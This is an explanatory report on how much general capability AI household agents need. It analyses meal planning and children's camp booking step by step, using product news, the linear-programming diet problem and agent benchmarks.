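# How much general capability household errands require

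## Household agents, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

A household agent is an AI system that carries out errands for a person or family by using their accounts, files and websites. An errand is a job that one person hands to another and that has a practical result, such as a booked place or a sold coat. Suppose a parent asks such an agent to go through the month's emails from school, find every permission slip that is due, fill in what it can and show the parent what is left. The parent expects a short list of trips and dates, and forms already filled in with the child's name, birthday and emergency contacts. The parent also expects the agent to ask about any fact it lacks, such as whether the child still needs an inhaler. The agent should send nothing to the school that an adult hasn't read.

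Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the Australian launch notice for one of these products, opens with nearly the same case, a busy parent with school emails scattered through an inbox and a slip deadline about to pass. The companies see a large market in such chores. OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, wrote in a post that the average US household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands, as reported in Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025).

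### The products in late 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it broadly, as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) lists small jobs such as sending an email and booking travel, and large ones such as setting up a new business. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that, six weeks after the launch, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and a quarter of them used it daily, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was more than $200. Meta hopes to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete.

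CC, one of Google's two products in this field, began as a daily briefing for one person. On 17 September 2026 Google turned it into a shared agent to help families "spend less time on logistics", as Shane wrote in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (2026). Users had been asking for more help with running a busy home, according to Lilly's *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos* (2026). Up to six people can share one CC, which has its own Google account and can access only what they choose to share with it. It fills in permission slips and activity registration forms, lists school supplies and writes weekly meal plans. It does not submit forms or make payments by itself, according to Oberoi's *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (2026). CC is still an experiment, open to people in the US through a waitlist.

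Gemini Spark, which Google announced in May 2026, is the broader of the two. It works in the background on Google's servers, even while the user's phone is locked. According to Sharma's *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (2026), by late July Google was offering it to AI Pro subscribers in the US and to subscribers on the more expensive AI Ultra plan in most of the world, except the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria.

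OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, by contrast, runs on Codex, an agent that OpenAI built for programmers, and its suggested uses are office jobs such as preparing for a sales meeting. More than five million people use Codex each week, over a million of them for tasks outside software, according to company figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark* doubted that ordinary users want to do that and "hand over the keys to their calendar".

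It's harder to tell how many families hand over whole errands. Axios' *AI moves into family life* reports that 81% of parents in a survey by Lurie Children's Hospital had used AI for parenting tasks, but that figure includes parents who have only asked a chatbot a question about bedtime. The same article mentions Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive in a family with seven children, whose several agents shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. Most parents' use is probably much closer to asking a chatbot questions. One employee in Google's post about how its own staff use Gemini as parents has it write weekly meal plans and grocery lists, whereas an agent that did the whole errand would also get the groceries.

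### Model, harness and agent

Whether an AI only gives advice or finishes an errand depends mostly on the software around it. A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns text or an image into more text. It can't open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the software that lets the model read files, use tools and act, and an agent is the model and harness working together.

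With the permission slips, the harness starts by sending the model the parent's request and a list of tools for searching the mail, opening attachments and filling in forms. The model outputs the name of a tool and how to use it, for instance to search for everything from the school's address since the first of the month. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, then the model processes the longer text and names the next tool. This loop continues until the model writes a message to the parent instead of calling a tool. The arrangement differs from an ordinary program because nobody wrote the steps for this school in advance.

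Product names blur these distinctions. Muse is an agent, and Muse Spark is the model inside it (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). But Gemini Spark is an agent. According to a Google post that Gizmodo reproduced, its model at launch was Gemini 3.5, and Google built it on Antigravity, which Data Phoenix calls an "agentic harness". OpenClaw is a harness that comes without a model.

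Restraints can also be outside the model. Muse works alongside Sentinel, a separate agent that checks that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. Such a check can stop an action without reducing the model's ability to attempt it.

### What "narrow" can describe

A buyer told that an assistant is "narrow", meaning that it does one kind of job, might understand the word in any of four ways, which support very different conclusions about safety.

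A system's ability is what it can do when someone tries to get it to. A small program that finds dates in scanned letters is narrow in ability, because no instruction will make it write an email to the head teacher.

Training is what the system learned from. A program trained only on scanned letters will usually be narrow in ability as well. But a company can take a general-purpose model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and used for many jobs, and train it further on ten thousand school forms. The company might then call the result a school-forms model. The model can probably still do most of what it could do before, although the further training may weaken some of those abilities.

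Use is what people ask of the system, or what the advertising suggests they ask. It can change without any engineering. Codex was a tool for programmers until many people started giving it other work. The maker can also move the boundary. In October 2026 Google began combining Spark, which runs errands, with the main all-purpose Gemini chat, so the two now share an app (Li, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, 2026).

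Authority is what the agent has permission to do, and it's the easiest of the four to change. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) records that users could connect apps of their choice from 29 June, and that on 1 July Google started to add Instacart, for groceries, and OpenTable, for restaurant bookings. Both changes let the agent do more by adding connections, and neither needs a more capable model.

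CC is the clearest example of an assistant that can be narrow in some of these senses and not others. It is narrow in use, since Google offers it for running a home, and narrow in authority, since it can't submit a form or pay. But Google built CC to make Gemini, a general-purpose model, more useful in everyday life, so there is little reason to think CC is narrow in training or in what the underlying model could do with a different harness. A parent may reasonably find the limits on CC's authority reassuring, but the usual safety claim for narrow assistants relies on inability, and these limits are not evidence of that.

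### What "general" can describe

"General" is also ambiguous. It can mean breadth, the capacity to do many different jobs, or it can mean the ability to do an unfamiliar job for which nobody prepared the system. Suppose a firm writes a separate routine for each of the thousand most common school forms. Its product would cover many forms but couldn't fill in a new one, whereas a parent who has filled in only six forms will manage a seventh.

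A system can become broad by combining many narrow parts. It is much less clear that combining them can also make it able to cope with the unfamiliar. That second sense of "general" seems to matter most in a household, where schools, shops and relatives keep producing situations that no designer listed.

Skill at very hard problems doesn't show that an AI can handle household errands either. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from early 2025, opens with a quip by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. The agents' test scores are the evidence for how reliable such planning has become since then.

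One way to measure how general an AI is is to borrow the tests that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on about a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 is AGI. The table shows the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Both models are old by now, so the scores mainly illustrate the method. The last column, which is not from the paper, relates each ability to the permission-slip errand.

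| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where the permission slips call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Knowing what a liability waiver is |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reading the newsletter, answering the form |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Counting days to a deadline, adding up costs |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Planning the work, guessing what a teacher needs to know |
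| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Keeping two children's details apart |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Recalling last term's correction about the inhaler |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Not inventing a doctor's phone number |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Reading a photographed form |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Hardly at all, unless the parent speaks the request |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Very little |
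| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Even this modest errand requires eight of the ten abilities, though most of them only at a low level. An agent could therefore need a wide range of abilities and still fall well short of AGI.

The total also does not show which kind of generality a system has. The ability to handle unfamiliar situations falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as solving new problems without relying only on learned habits. This reasoning carries a tenth of the weight, so a system could score 90 with none of it. They chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, which is defensible for a definition of AGI but possibly wrong for judging a household agent. They also say that their score excludes physical skill and economically valuable specialised know-how, and that it does not directly predict which work AI will automate.

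The zeros for memory storage are consistent with the 2025 essay, which started from everyday jobs instead of psychological tests. The experts its author consulted broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome. Hendrycks and colleagues count following a person's preferences and corrections over time, without being prompted, as a memory storage skill, and a family assistant's work consists largely of this. A harness can supply some of this ability by saving notes and feeding them back to the model, and CC does build up a memory of favourite restaurants and regular groceries. An agent's usefulness can therefore differ quite a lot from its model's score.

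### Two questions, and a way to answer them

The question is whether a useful household agent must be general in either sense and, if so, how much of the claim that narrow assistants are safe still holds. If systems with narrow abilities can do ordinary errands well, families can have the help without the worries that come with more capable AI. If they can't, the label "narrow" refers to an agent's use or authority rather than its ability, and someone has to argue for its safety on other grounds.

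How much general capability an errand requires depends on what it consists of. Consider three examples: planning and buying a week of meals, booking children's holiday camps, and selling outgrown clothes. The work in each can be divided using four stages that the sociologist Allison Daminger identified in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019): anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them, and monitoring the result. Daminger interviewed both members of 35 couples about the thinking involved in running a home. The women did more of it overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring, while both partners took part in decisions about equally.

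Daminger's stages are useful here because they include parts that are easy to overlook. Demonstrations of AI agents tend to begin after a person has typed a request, when that person has already done the anticipating. The stages leave out carrying out the task, such as typing and paying, because Daminger was studying thought. For an agent, that work must be added, and it fits naturally between deciding and monitoring.

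This report marks each step within a stage as fixed, specialist or open-ended. Ordinary software can do a fixed step by following a rule written in advance. A system trained for a single job can do a specialist step, such as naming a brand from a photo. An open-ended step needs judgement about facts nobody could list in advance. The marks are this report's own, not Daminger's. They depend on what the step requires, so copying a birthday into a box is a fixed step even if a general-purpose model does it.

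The steps in handling permission slips can be roughly sorted into fixed, specialist and open-ended. At the anticipating stage, picking out emails that contain a form and a due date is specialist, while noticing that the museum trip falls on the day the child's grandmother is visiting, and that this family would mind, is open-ended. Identifying options might mean finding out which of three activity days accept eight-year-olds, which is fixed if the school publishes the age limits in a table. Deciding whether a nervous child should go on the overnight trip is open-ended, and most parents would want to make that decision themselves. Copying names and phone numbers into labelled fields is fixed, or specialist if the form is a crooked photograph. Monitoring starts with checking whether the school has replied by Thursday, which is fixed, but becomes open-ended if the reply is "fine, but see me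 about lunch".

Three marks make a coarse scale, and researchers have published finer ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Each scale runs from level 0, no demand, up to level 5 and beyond. Some cover kinds of knowledge, and others abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling what other people think. Because the ratings describe the task, researchers can compare them with a profile of a system's abilities and predict whether it will succeed on new questions.

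The box at the bottom of the form asks whether there is anything the staff should know about the child. An informal rating, by hand, might put filling it in at level 3 for modelling other minds, since the answer depends on what a teacher on a coach would need. It might also rate a 3 for picking out the relevant facts from years of family email and for recognising what one doesn't know. It would rate about 2 for everyday knowledge and 0 for formal science. Copying the child's birthday would rate 0 or 1 on everything. Another rater could easily shift these numbers by a level, but the gap between the two steps would remain.

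ADeLe also has limits for errands. Zhou and colleagues developed it on questions from existing AI tests, whereas in an errand each step affects the next. They also define a system's ability as the difficulty level at which it succeeds about half the time, and a parent would want much better odds from an agent filling in a box about allergies.

The marks can also change as the services an agent deals with change. A step may be open-ended only because every school and shop has a different website. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a shared standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, through which a customer's agent would deal directly with a business's agent. Osmonbekov quotes Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, as expecting the market to move away from agents that find their way around "every digital experience like a human". If she is right, some steps that now call for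 judgement will become fixed, but those involving the nervous child and the overnight trip will not.

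## Planning and buying a week of family meals

Mathematicians had solved one part of meal planning by the late 1940s. In 1945 the economist George Stigler used the prices of 77 foods to ask how cheaply a person could get enough calories and eight other nutrients. Economists call this the diet problem, and it is still the clearest example of how ordinary software can help plan a family's dinners.

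### The diet problem

The diet problem is a linear program. That means the quantity to minimise and all the limits are simple sums, in which each amount of food counts in proportion to its size. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* works through an example with three foods:

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A per serving | Calories per serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
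| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

A day's food must contain at least 5,000 units of vitamin A and 2,000 calories, with no more than ten servings of any one food. (The example also has upper limits on vitamin A and calories, which make no difference to the answer.) If c, m and b are the servings of corn, milk and bread, the task is to minimise the cost, 0.18c + 0.23m + 0.05b, subject to these limits:

- vitamin A: 107c + 500m ≥ 5,000
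- calories: 72c + 121m + 65b ≥ 2,000
- servings: c, m and b each between 0 and 10

Bread is the cheapest source of calories, so the best diet includes all ten permitted servings. Milk is the cheapest source of vitamin A, and ten servings supply exactly 5,000 units. Together, the bread and milk provide 1,860 calories, 140 short of the required 2,000. Only corn can make up the difference, and at 72 calories per serving, that takes 1.94 servings. The day's food costs $3.15.

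The ten-serving limit only makes the menu a little more bearable and has no nutritional purpose. Without it, the cheapest diet would be ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread, with no corn, for $2.91.

Stigler had no exact method for finding the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. By trial and elimination he reached one costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which starts from one permitted solution and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Nine clerks with desk calculators tested it on Stigler's data. It took them about 120 working days in total to find a diet costing $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025). A phone could now do the same calculation in well under a second.

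Hardly anyone would want to eat Stigler's diet. *The Stigler diet is still as cheap as can be*, from the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It, lists one version as wheat flour, pancake flour, cabbage, spinach and a little pork liver. Professional dieticians' cheap menus cost two or three times as much. Stigler attributed the difference to taste, variety, the prestige of certain foods and other cultural matters, which are most of what a family talks about when it plans dinner.

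### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight, Dantzig used linear programming to plan his own diet, as he recounts in a 1990 memoir also called "The Diet Problem". He entered data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer and set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He had the program maximise the feeling of being full rather than minimise cost, and measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

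As Conversable Economist retells it, the first menu was odd but possible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so the formula counted every gallon as filling. Dantzig decided vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes.

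The program's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so he limited bran too. The program replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which apparently has similar nutrients. Anne then put him on her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Removing vinegar corrected for an error in a table. The limit on bouillon added a fact about salt that the official requirements left out because everybody knew it. The limit on bran was a weaker fix because it covered only bran, while the real objection was to eating two pounds of any such food. Dantzig could have kept adding limits for a long time, whereas Anne could reject a menu she had never seen without needing a rule for it.

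### Why search is not the obstacle

Most families choose among recipes rather than nutrients, and their plans can't include fractions of a dish. If a family knows 20 recipes and wants seven different dinners, a computer could check every possible week. There are 77,520 sets of seven recipes, and each set can be arranged in 5,040 orders, which makes about 391 million possible weeks. A program that checks a million of them per second would finish in six and a half minutes.

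The program would seldom have to check them all. Suppose the daughter is allergic to nuts and six of the recipes contain them. The other 14 recipes give only 3,432 sets of seven. Suppose also that football leaves time for only a quick dish on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and that five of the 14 are quick. About 1.9 million ordered weeks remain, which the program could check in two seconds. With thousands of recipes, it couldn't list every week, but standard optimisation methods can find a good one without doing so.

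A language model that writes a menu unaided may do worse at the nutritional arithmetic than the clerks of 1947. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* examined meal plans from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and found them too low in energy. An agent's harness can avoid that error by passing the arithmetic to an ordinary program. But no program can account for a nut allergy or football until someone has mentioned it.

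### Learning who eats what

The errand therefore starts with finding out about the family. An agent has to choose what to ask, what to infer from old messages and orders, and how strictly to follow each answer. This requires language, memory and a good sense of what people mean. "No fish for Sam" might mean that Sam is allergic to fish, generally dislikes it, or just didn't want it that evening.

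*Food4All* (2025), a test of agents that refer people to food aid, found strong overall performance. Errors were concentrated in deciding which statements to treat as firm limits and in carrying the search results over into the final recommendation. Some preferences can't be found by asking directly. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes cases in which users don't know what they want until something in the conversation brings it out. For example, a parent may not realise they object to three mince dinners in one week until they see them in the plan. Showing a draft is probably the best way to bring out such preferences.

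Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that a designer can't list in advance every preference a shopper might have, even for a cake. In their example, the shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" after a question, and later names brands. Earlier mathematical models of assistance assumed one unchanging goal from a known list. In their method, a language model suggests possible goals in plain sentences after each exchange, drops the ones that no longer fit and ranks the rest. The agent acts on the likely goals and can ask about the others. Ma and colleagues report that this matched users' wishes better than methods without explicit goal tracking, in grocery shopping and two other settings. The method depends on a general-purpose model because the possible goals aren't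 fixed in advance.

A narrower product with a sign-up form for allergies, dislikes and budget may be enough for many households, since their needs may not change much from week to week. But a form misses what neither the designer nor the family thinks to mention. *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations* looked at plans for people with kidney disease and found that they included brown rice, quinoa, tofu and hummus, which people in the area seldom bought or ate. Patients filling in a form would be unlikely to think of ruling out these foods.

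Two tests measure how well agents handle needs that users leave unstated, though neither is about food. One of them, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), ran 16 models through 205 simulated phone and computer tasks, each with an unspoken requirement. The best model met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. The tasks were unusually hard by design, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any that every model passed.

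A more recent test by Visa is closer to shopping. Simulated shoppers had a list of needs for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance but volunteered only some of them, so the agents had to find out the rest. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the 22 agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two 82%. Groceries may well be easier, since a family buys much the same things every week and an agent can learn from past orders.

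Agents can also learn the wrong preferences. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether agents' memory software turns a single proposal into a lasting preference. The proposal was recorded as a general preference in 75% of stored memories when the user explicitly agreed to it, and in 35% when the user merely went along with it. One memory system, LangMem, recorded a general preference almost as often when the user hadn't taken up the proposal at all. An agent could therefore keep planning lentil curry for a family that ate it once out of politeness. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists a more dangerous error among the risks it tests, in which an agent assumes there is no allergy risk because no one has complained about allergies before.

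A mistake at this step usually shows as food left on plates, and sometimes only after several weeks.

### From the cupboard to the shopping list

An agent can check the cupboard by asking the family, keeping a running count from past orders or working from a photo. Recognising food in a photo is a specialist step, and the nearest measurements come from photos of plates. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026), eight recent models estimated from photos how many grams people had eaten in a feeding trial. Their average errors ranged from about 19% of the true average weight for Gemini 4 Argon to 38% for Haiku 5.5, and all eight tended to guess low. An agent with the same tendency would buy rice the family already had. Cupboards are also harder than plates in some ways, because jars stand behind other jars and a photo doesn't show how full a cereal box is.

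The choice of dishes should depend partly on what is already in the cupboard. In The Inquirer's *Tired of meal planning or nagging your spouse?*, Stanford University dietitian Vijaya Parameswaran advises people to tell an app what they have and ask what they can make with it, instead of asking what to buy. Choosing dishes then means weighing cost against effort, and familiar dishes against new ones. Software trained on recipe ratings can do part of this. It is less likely to account for a son who will eat the stew if it is called something else, or a father who wants something easy after a hard week. If the dishes are badly chosen, the family may order pizza even though the plan meets every stated limit.

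Once someone has said which nights are short and who will be home, a program can fit the dishes to the week by a fixed procedure. The founders of the meal app Mealime describe their next product, Cookroom, as a planner for families in which "everyone eats different things at different times". A program can treat such a family's week as several smaller meal plans that share some ingredients, which makes the calculation larger but not different in kind. Mistakes become apparent on the night, for instance when the plan has a two-hour roast on a football evening.

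Writing the shopping list is mostly arithmetic. Software adds up the ingredients, converts cups to grams, subtracts what is in the cupboard and rounds up to the sizes that shops sell. But an omission causes no trouble until someone starts to cook. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call errors like this latent failures. Their example is a cake made without baking powder, which mixes and bakes normally but doesn't rise.

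Lu and colleagues had six models write step-by-step plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors, and 29% to 56% contained a latent failure. These numbers overstate the problem for a weekly menu, because the simulator also counted slips that a human cook would never notice, such as picking something up with full hands. Prompting the models to work through the state of the kitchen before each action reduced latent failures by up to 72%.

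### Comparing shops and placing the order

Price comparison requires little judgement once the agent has matched products across shops. A 500-gram bag of pasta at $1.50 costs $3 a kilo, so a one-kilo bag at $2.60 is the better buy if the family will eat it all. Agents can still miss the better buy. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test of eight language models in a simulated shop, run by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and the experimenters charged them an artificial cost for looking at product details. Code that always looks up the weight and divides the price by it would not have this problem.

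Discounts complicate the comparison but don't call for much more judgement. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 291 tasks in a simulated store, including group meals and takeaway orders. Each task had a budget and five or six coupons. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, got everything right in 61.2% of the tasks. It kept to the budget in 86.3% and chose the best coupons in 94.2%, but with reasoning switched off it chose the best coupons in only 39.2%. An ordinary program can find the best combination of coupons every time, and Li and colleagues used one to help build the test.

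In about one task in six, the same agent's basket didn't match what the shopper wanted, and a coupon program can't fix that. The overall score is somewhat harsh because agents also had to explain their plans well and report every price accurately. Newer models have come out since.

The agent then has to order the groceries. It can fill a basket for a person to check, or pay as well. Sina's *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗？* (2026) describes a test by the research firm Bernstein in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Alexa and Walmart's Sparky all failed to complete a purchase, even of a carton of milk. Payment was the main obstacle, and the assistants also got prices wrong. The payment failures may have had more to do with what shops and banks allow than with what the models can do, and Muse and other agents have since made purchases.

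Shops have also built their own assistants. Instacart launched one called Clementine in September 2026 to help customers decide what to buy (Moon, 2026, *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*). The company had already found that an assistant that fills the cart led to larger orders, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026). Larger orders benefit Instacart, but they don't show whether a family on a budget is forgetting fewer items or buying more unnecessary ones.

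### Substitutions and changed plans

When an item is out of stock, the family can accept a replacement, take a refund, try another shop or cook something else. The right choice depends on why the item was on the list. Milk with some lemon juice can replace buttermilk in pancakes, but it won't please a grandfather who drinks buttermilk by the glass. If the shop offers almond milk in place of oat milk and the daughter is allergic to almonds, the family has to refuse it.

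Checking a replacement against a known allergy is a fixed step if the ingredient data are right. *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification* describes a meal recommender that checks its suggestions against explicit constraints instead of relying on what a language model generates. Working out what the family wanted the buttermilk for is open-ended. Shops and agents don't seem to publish how often their replacements are wrong, so there is no good error rate for this step. Families often notice a bad replacement only when they unpack the bags.

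Plans also change after the food has arrived. A child falls ill, or a friend stays for dinner on a night when there are only enough chops for the family. A program can easily recalculate the week, but an agent first has to recognize that the message "Leo's coming back with us after practice" affects dinner. If it misses this, the parent won't find out until dinner that they are one chop short. It also helps to know whether Leo eats pork, and that the fish won't keep until Friday.

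### A meal app and a general agent

Ollie began as an app for meal planning and grocery shopping. The Inquirer reported that more than 50,000 families used it in 2025. Brit Kwait, a vegan mother of three in Chicago whose family is vegetarian and picky, estimated that it saved her up to five hours of planning a week. She typed in what was on sale at her local shop, and Ollie suggested recipes. At first the suggestions were too repetitive, so she learned to ask it to "be more inventive". Courtney Johnson, the only gluten-free member of her household, went through Ollie's choices with her husband once a week before shopping. The app could also send the shopping list to Instacart or Amazon Fresh.

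In *Automating the Everyday*, Maurer gave ChatGPT's agent the same kind of job. Maurer has three children aged 14 to 20 and wanted healthier meals on a budget of under $300. The agent planned a week of meals with recipes, took account of the weekly offers at two supermarkets and filled a basket at each. Maurer checked the logins and adjusted some items. The agent did more of the errand than Ollie did for Kwait, who had to look up the offers herself. Maurer wrote that the project "wasn't perfect" but didn't list the mistakes.

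A general agent that fills a basket can add items nobody asked for. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that an agent working for the investor Matt Smith added four 18-egg cartons to a basket, which Smith then checked out himself. Eggs weren't on Smith's list, and the agent couldn't explain why it had added them. This is one man's account, so it doesn't show how common such orders are. A simple rule that every item in the basket must match a line on the list would have caught the error.

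No published test seems to compare Ollie with a general agent on the same week of meals, so any comparison of their error rates has to be indirect. The best evidence about specialised systems comes from medicine. Experts rated the diet plans of *Med-Diet*, a system for people with chronic diseases, as safer than those of several general-purpose models. One of these, GPT-4o, suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid. On allergies, the review *Large language models in clinical nutrition* describes a study in which ChatGPT usually left out the allergen but put almond milk in a nut-free diet. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. A parent of a child with a severe allergy still has good reason to want the fixed check as well, whichever product they use.

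Ollie began as a meal app, but by September 2026 it also handled family schedules and payments, according to Ramesh (2026), in *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding*. It was due to shut down on 6 November. Its chief executive, Bill Lennon, blamed competition from assistants including Muse, according to Chen (2026), in *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*. This suggests that a separate family app is hard to sell when a general one is available, but it doesn't show that Ollie was worse at planning meals.

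### How many steps are open-ended

The table gives each step one mark, according to the hardest thing that it regularly requires once the earlier steps are complete.

| Step | Kind | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who eats what | Open-ended | People leave out, or don't yet know, what matters to them |
| Check the cupboard | Specialist | Recognising food and judging amounts from a photo |
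| Choose dishes | Open-ended | Meeting the stated limits doesn't mean the family will eat it |
| Fit them to the week | Fixed | A search over known dishes and known free time |
| Write the list | Fixed | Adding, converting and subtracting |
| Compare shops | Fixed | Unit prices, delivery fees and coupons |
| Order | Fixed | Filling a basket from a list and checking it against the list |
| Handle substitutions | Open-ended | The right replacement depends on what the item was for |
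| Adjust when plans change | Open-ended | Any message might turn out to affect dinner |

Four of the nine steps are open-ended, four are fixed and one is specialist, though some of these classifications are debatable. A family with simple tastes could leave the choice of dishes to a specialist recommender. Fitting dishes to the week becomes open-ended if the agent has to work out from a messy calendar who will be home. A reasonable count of open-ended steps would be between three and five.

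Kwait, Johnson and Maurer all did part of the open-ended work themselves. They described what their families needed, reviewed the suggestions or corrected the basket. Their experience shows that software can save a parent hours on this errand without doing all of those steps alone.

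## Booking children's holiday camps

Holiday camps, which look after children during the day while school is closed, mostly open for booking once a season. The popular ones fill quickly, so a family can't easily fix a mistake the following week, as it can when planning dinners. Much of this errand therefore consists of doing things in the right order, months before the family needs the childcare.

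Toronto's city government runs a camp programme called CampTO. In February the City of Toronto (2026) announced more than 100,000 places for that summer, at 170 locations, for children aged four to 16. The camps would run from 29 June to 4 September, and general registration would open on 31 March at 7 a.m. Suppose a Toronto family has two children: Maya, who is nine, and Theo, who turns six on Wednesday 22 July. Both parents work and need childcare for the first eight weeks.

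### Noticing that August is a problem

Nobody asks the agent for anything in January, and a language model does nothing between requests, so the harness has to start it at set times or when something happens, such as an email arriving. This is ordinary engineering, and Gemini Spark already works in the background. It is harder for the model to recognise that something it has read calls for action. Suppose the children spent last August with their grandmother, and she now writes that she has a date for her hip operation. Her email doesn't mention the children or the summer, so the model has to infer that she may be unable to look after them this August and that they may need a camp.

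Registration dates change from year to year, so a simple yearly reminder is unreliable. CampTO's city-wide registration was in February in 2025, according to the City of Toronto (2025), and at the end of March in 2026. Hamilton, a nearby city, opened camp registration on 11 February at 8 a.m., according to the City of Hamilton's *Camp Guide Summer 2026* (2026). Toronto families who lived close enough to one of 35 centres with free programmes could register for camps there a week early. A program can check the cities' web pages for new dates, but someone must first tell it that the family needs camps this year.

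An agent can also speak up too often. If it looks for problems every morning from January through August, it decides 243 times whether to interrupt a parent. Interrupting needlessly on 5% of those mornings would mean about 12 needless interruptions, which a parent might accept about camps but not about every other subject the agent watches. An agent that waits for a request avoids this annoyance, but parents then have to anticipate problems themselves.

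### Finding camps and consulting the children

The city's booking site has filters for place, date and age, so ordinary software can search it. Each private camp has its own website, and a system trained to extract dates, ages and prices from web pages could put them in one table.

It's easy to compare the wrong dates when checking a child's age. CampTO has separate groups for ages four to five, six to 12 and 13 to 16, and the City of Toronto generally goes by the child's age on the first day of the programme. Theo will be five on Monday 20 July and six a week later, so he changes groups after four weeks and can't join Maya's group before then. Staff can make exceptions for some younger children if a parent contacts them before registration day, but never for a child under six. An agent that used Theo's age on the day of booking would put him in the wrong group for half the summer.

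Official instructions can also contradict each other. In its February news release, the City of Toronto told parents that they needed a "family and client number" to register, but its online booking guide states that these numbers are no longer in use, and none of its steps involves them. The guide is probably right, but only the news release is dated, so anyone following the simple rule of trusting the most recent dated page would look for numbers that the site doesn't need.

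The children's wishes are harder to find out than their ages. The city's specialised camps, CampTO Plus, include circus, magic, cooking, ball hockey and skateboarding. If Maya answers "I don't mind", she may mean it, she may want whatever her friend Priya chooses, or she may not want to go to camp at all. A parent may remember that she said the same about the swimming lessons she hated. The agent can ask her, but many parents would rather do it themselves. They would still welcome a reminder that skateboarders must bring their own board, helmet and pads.

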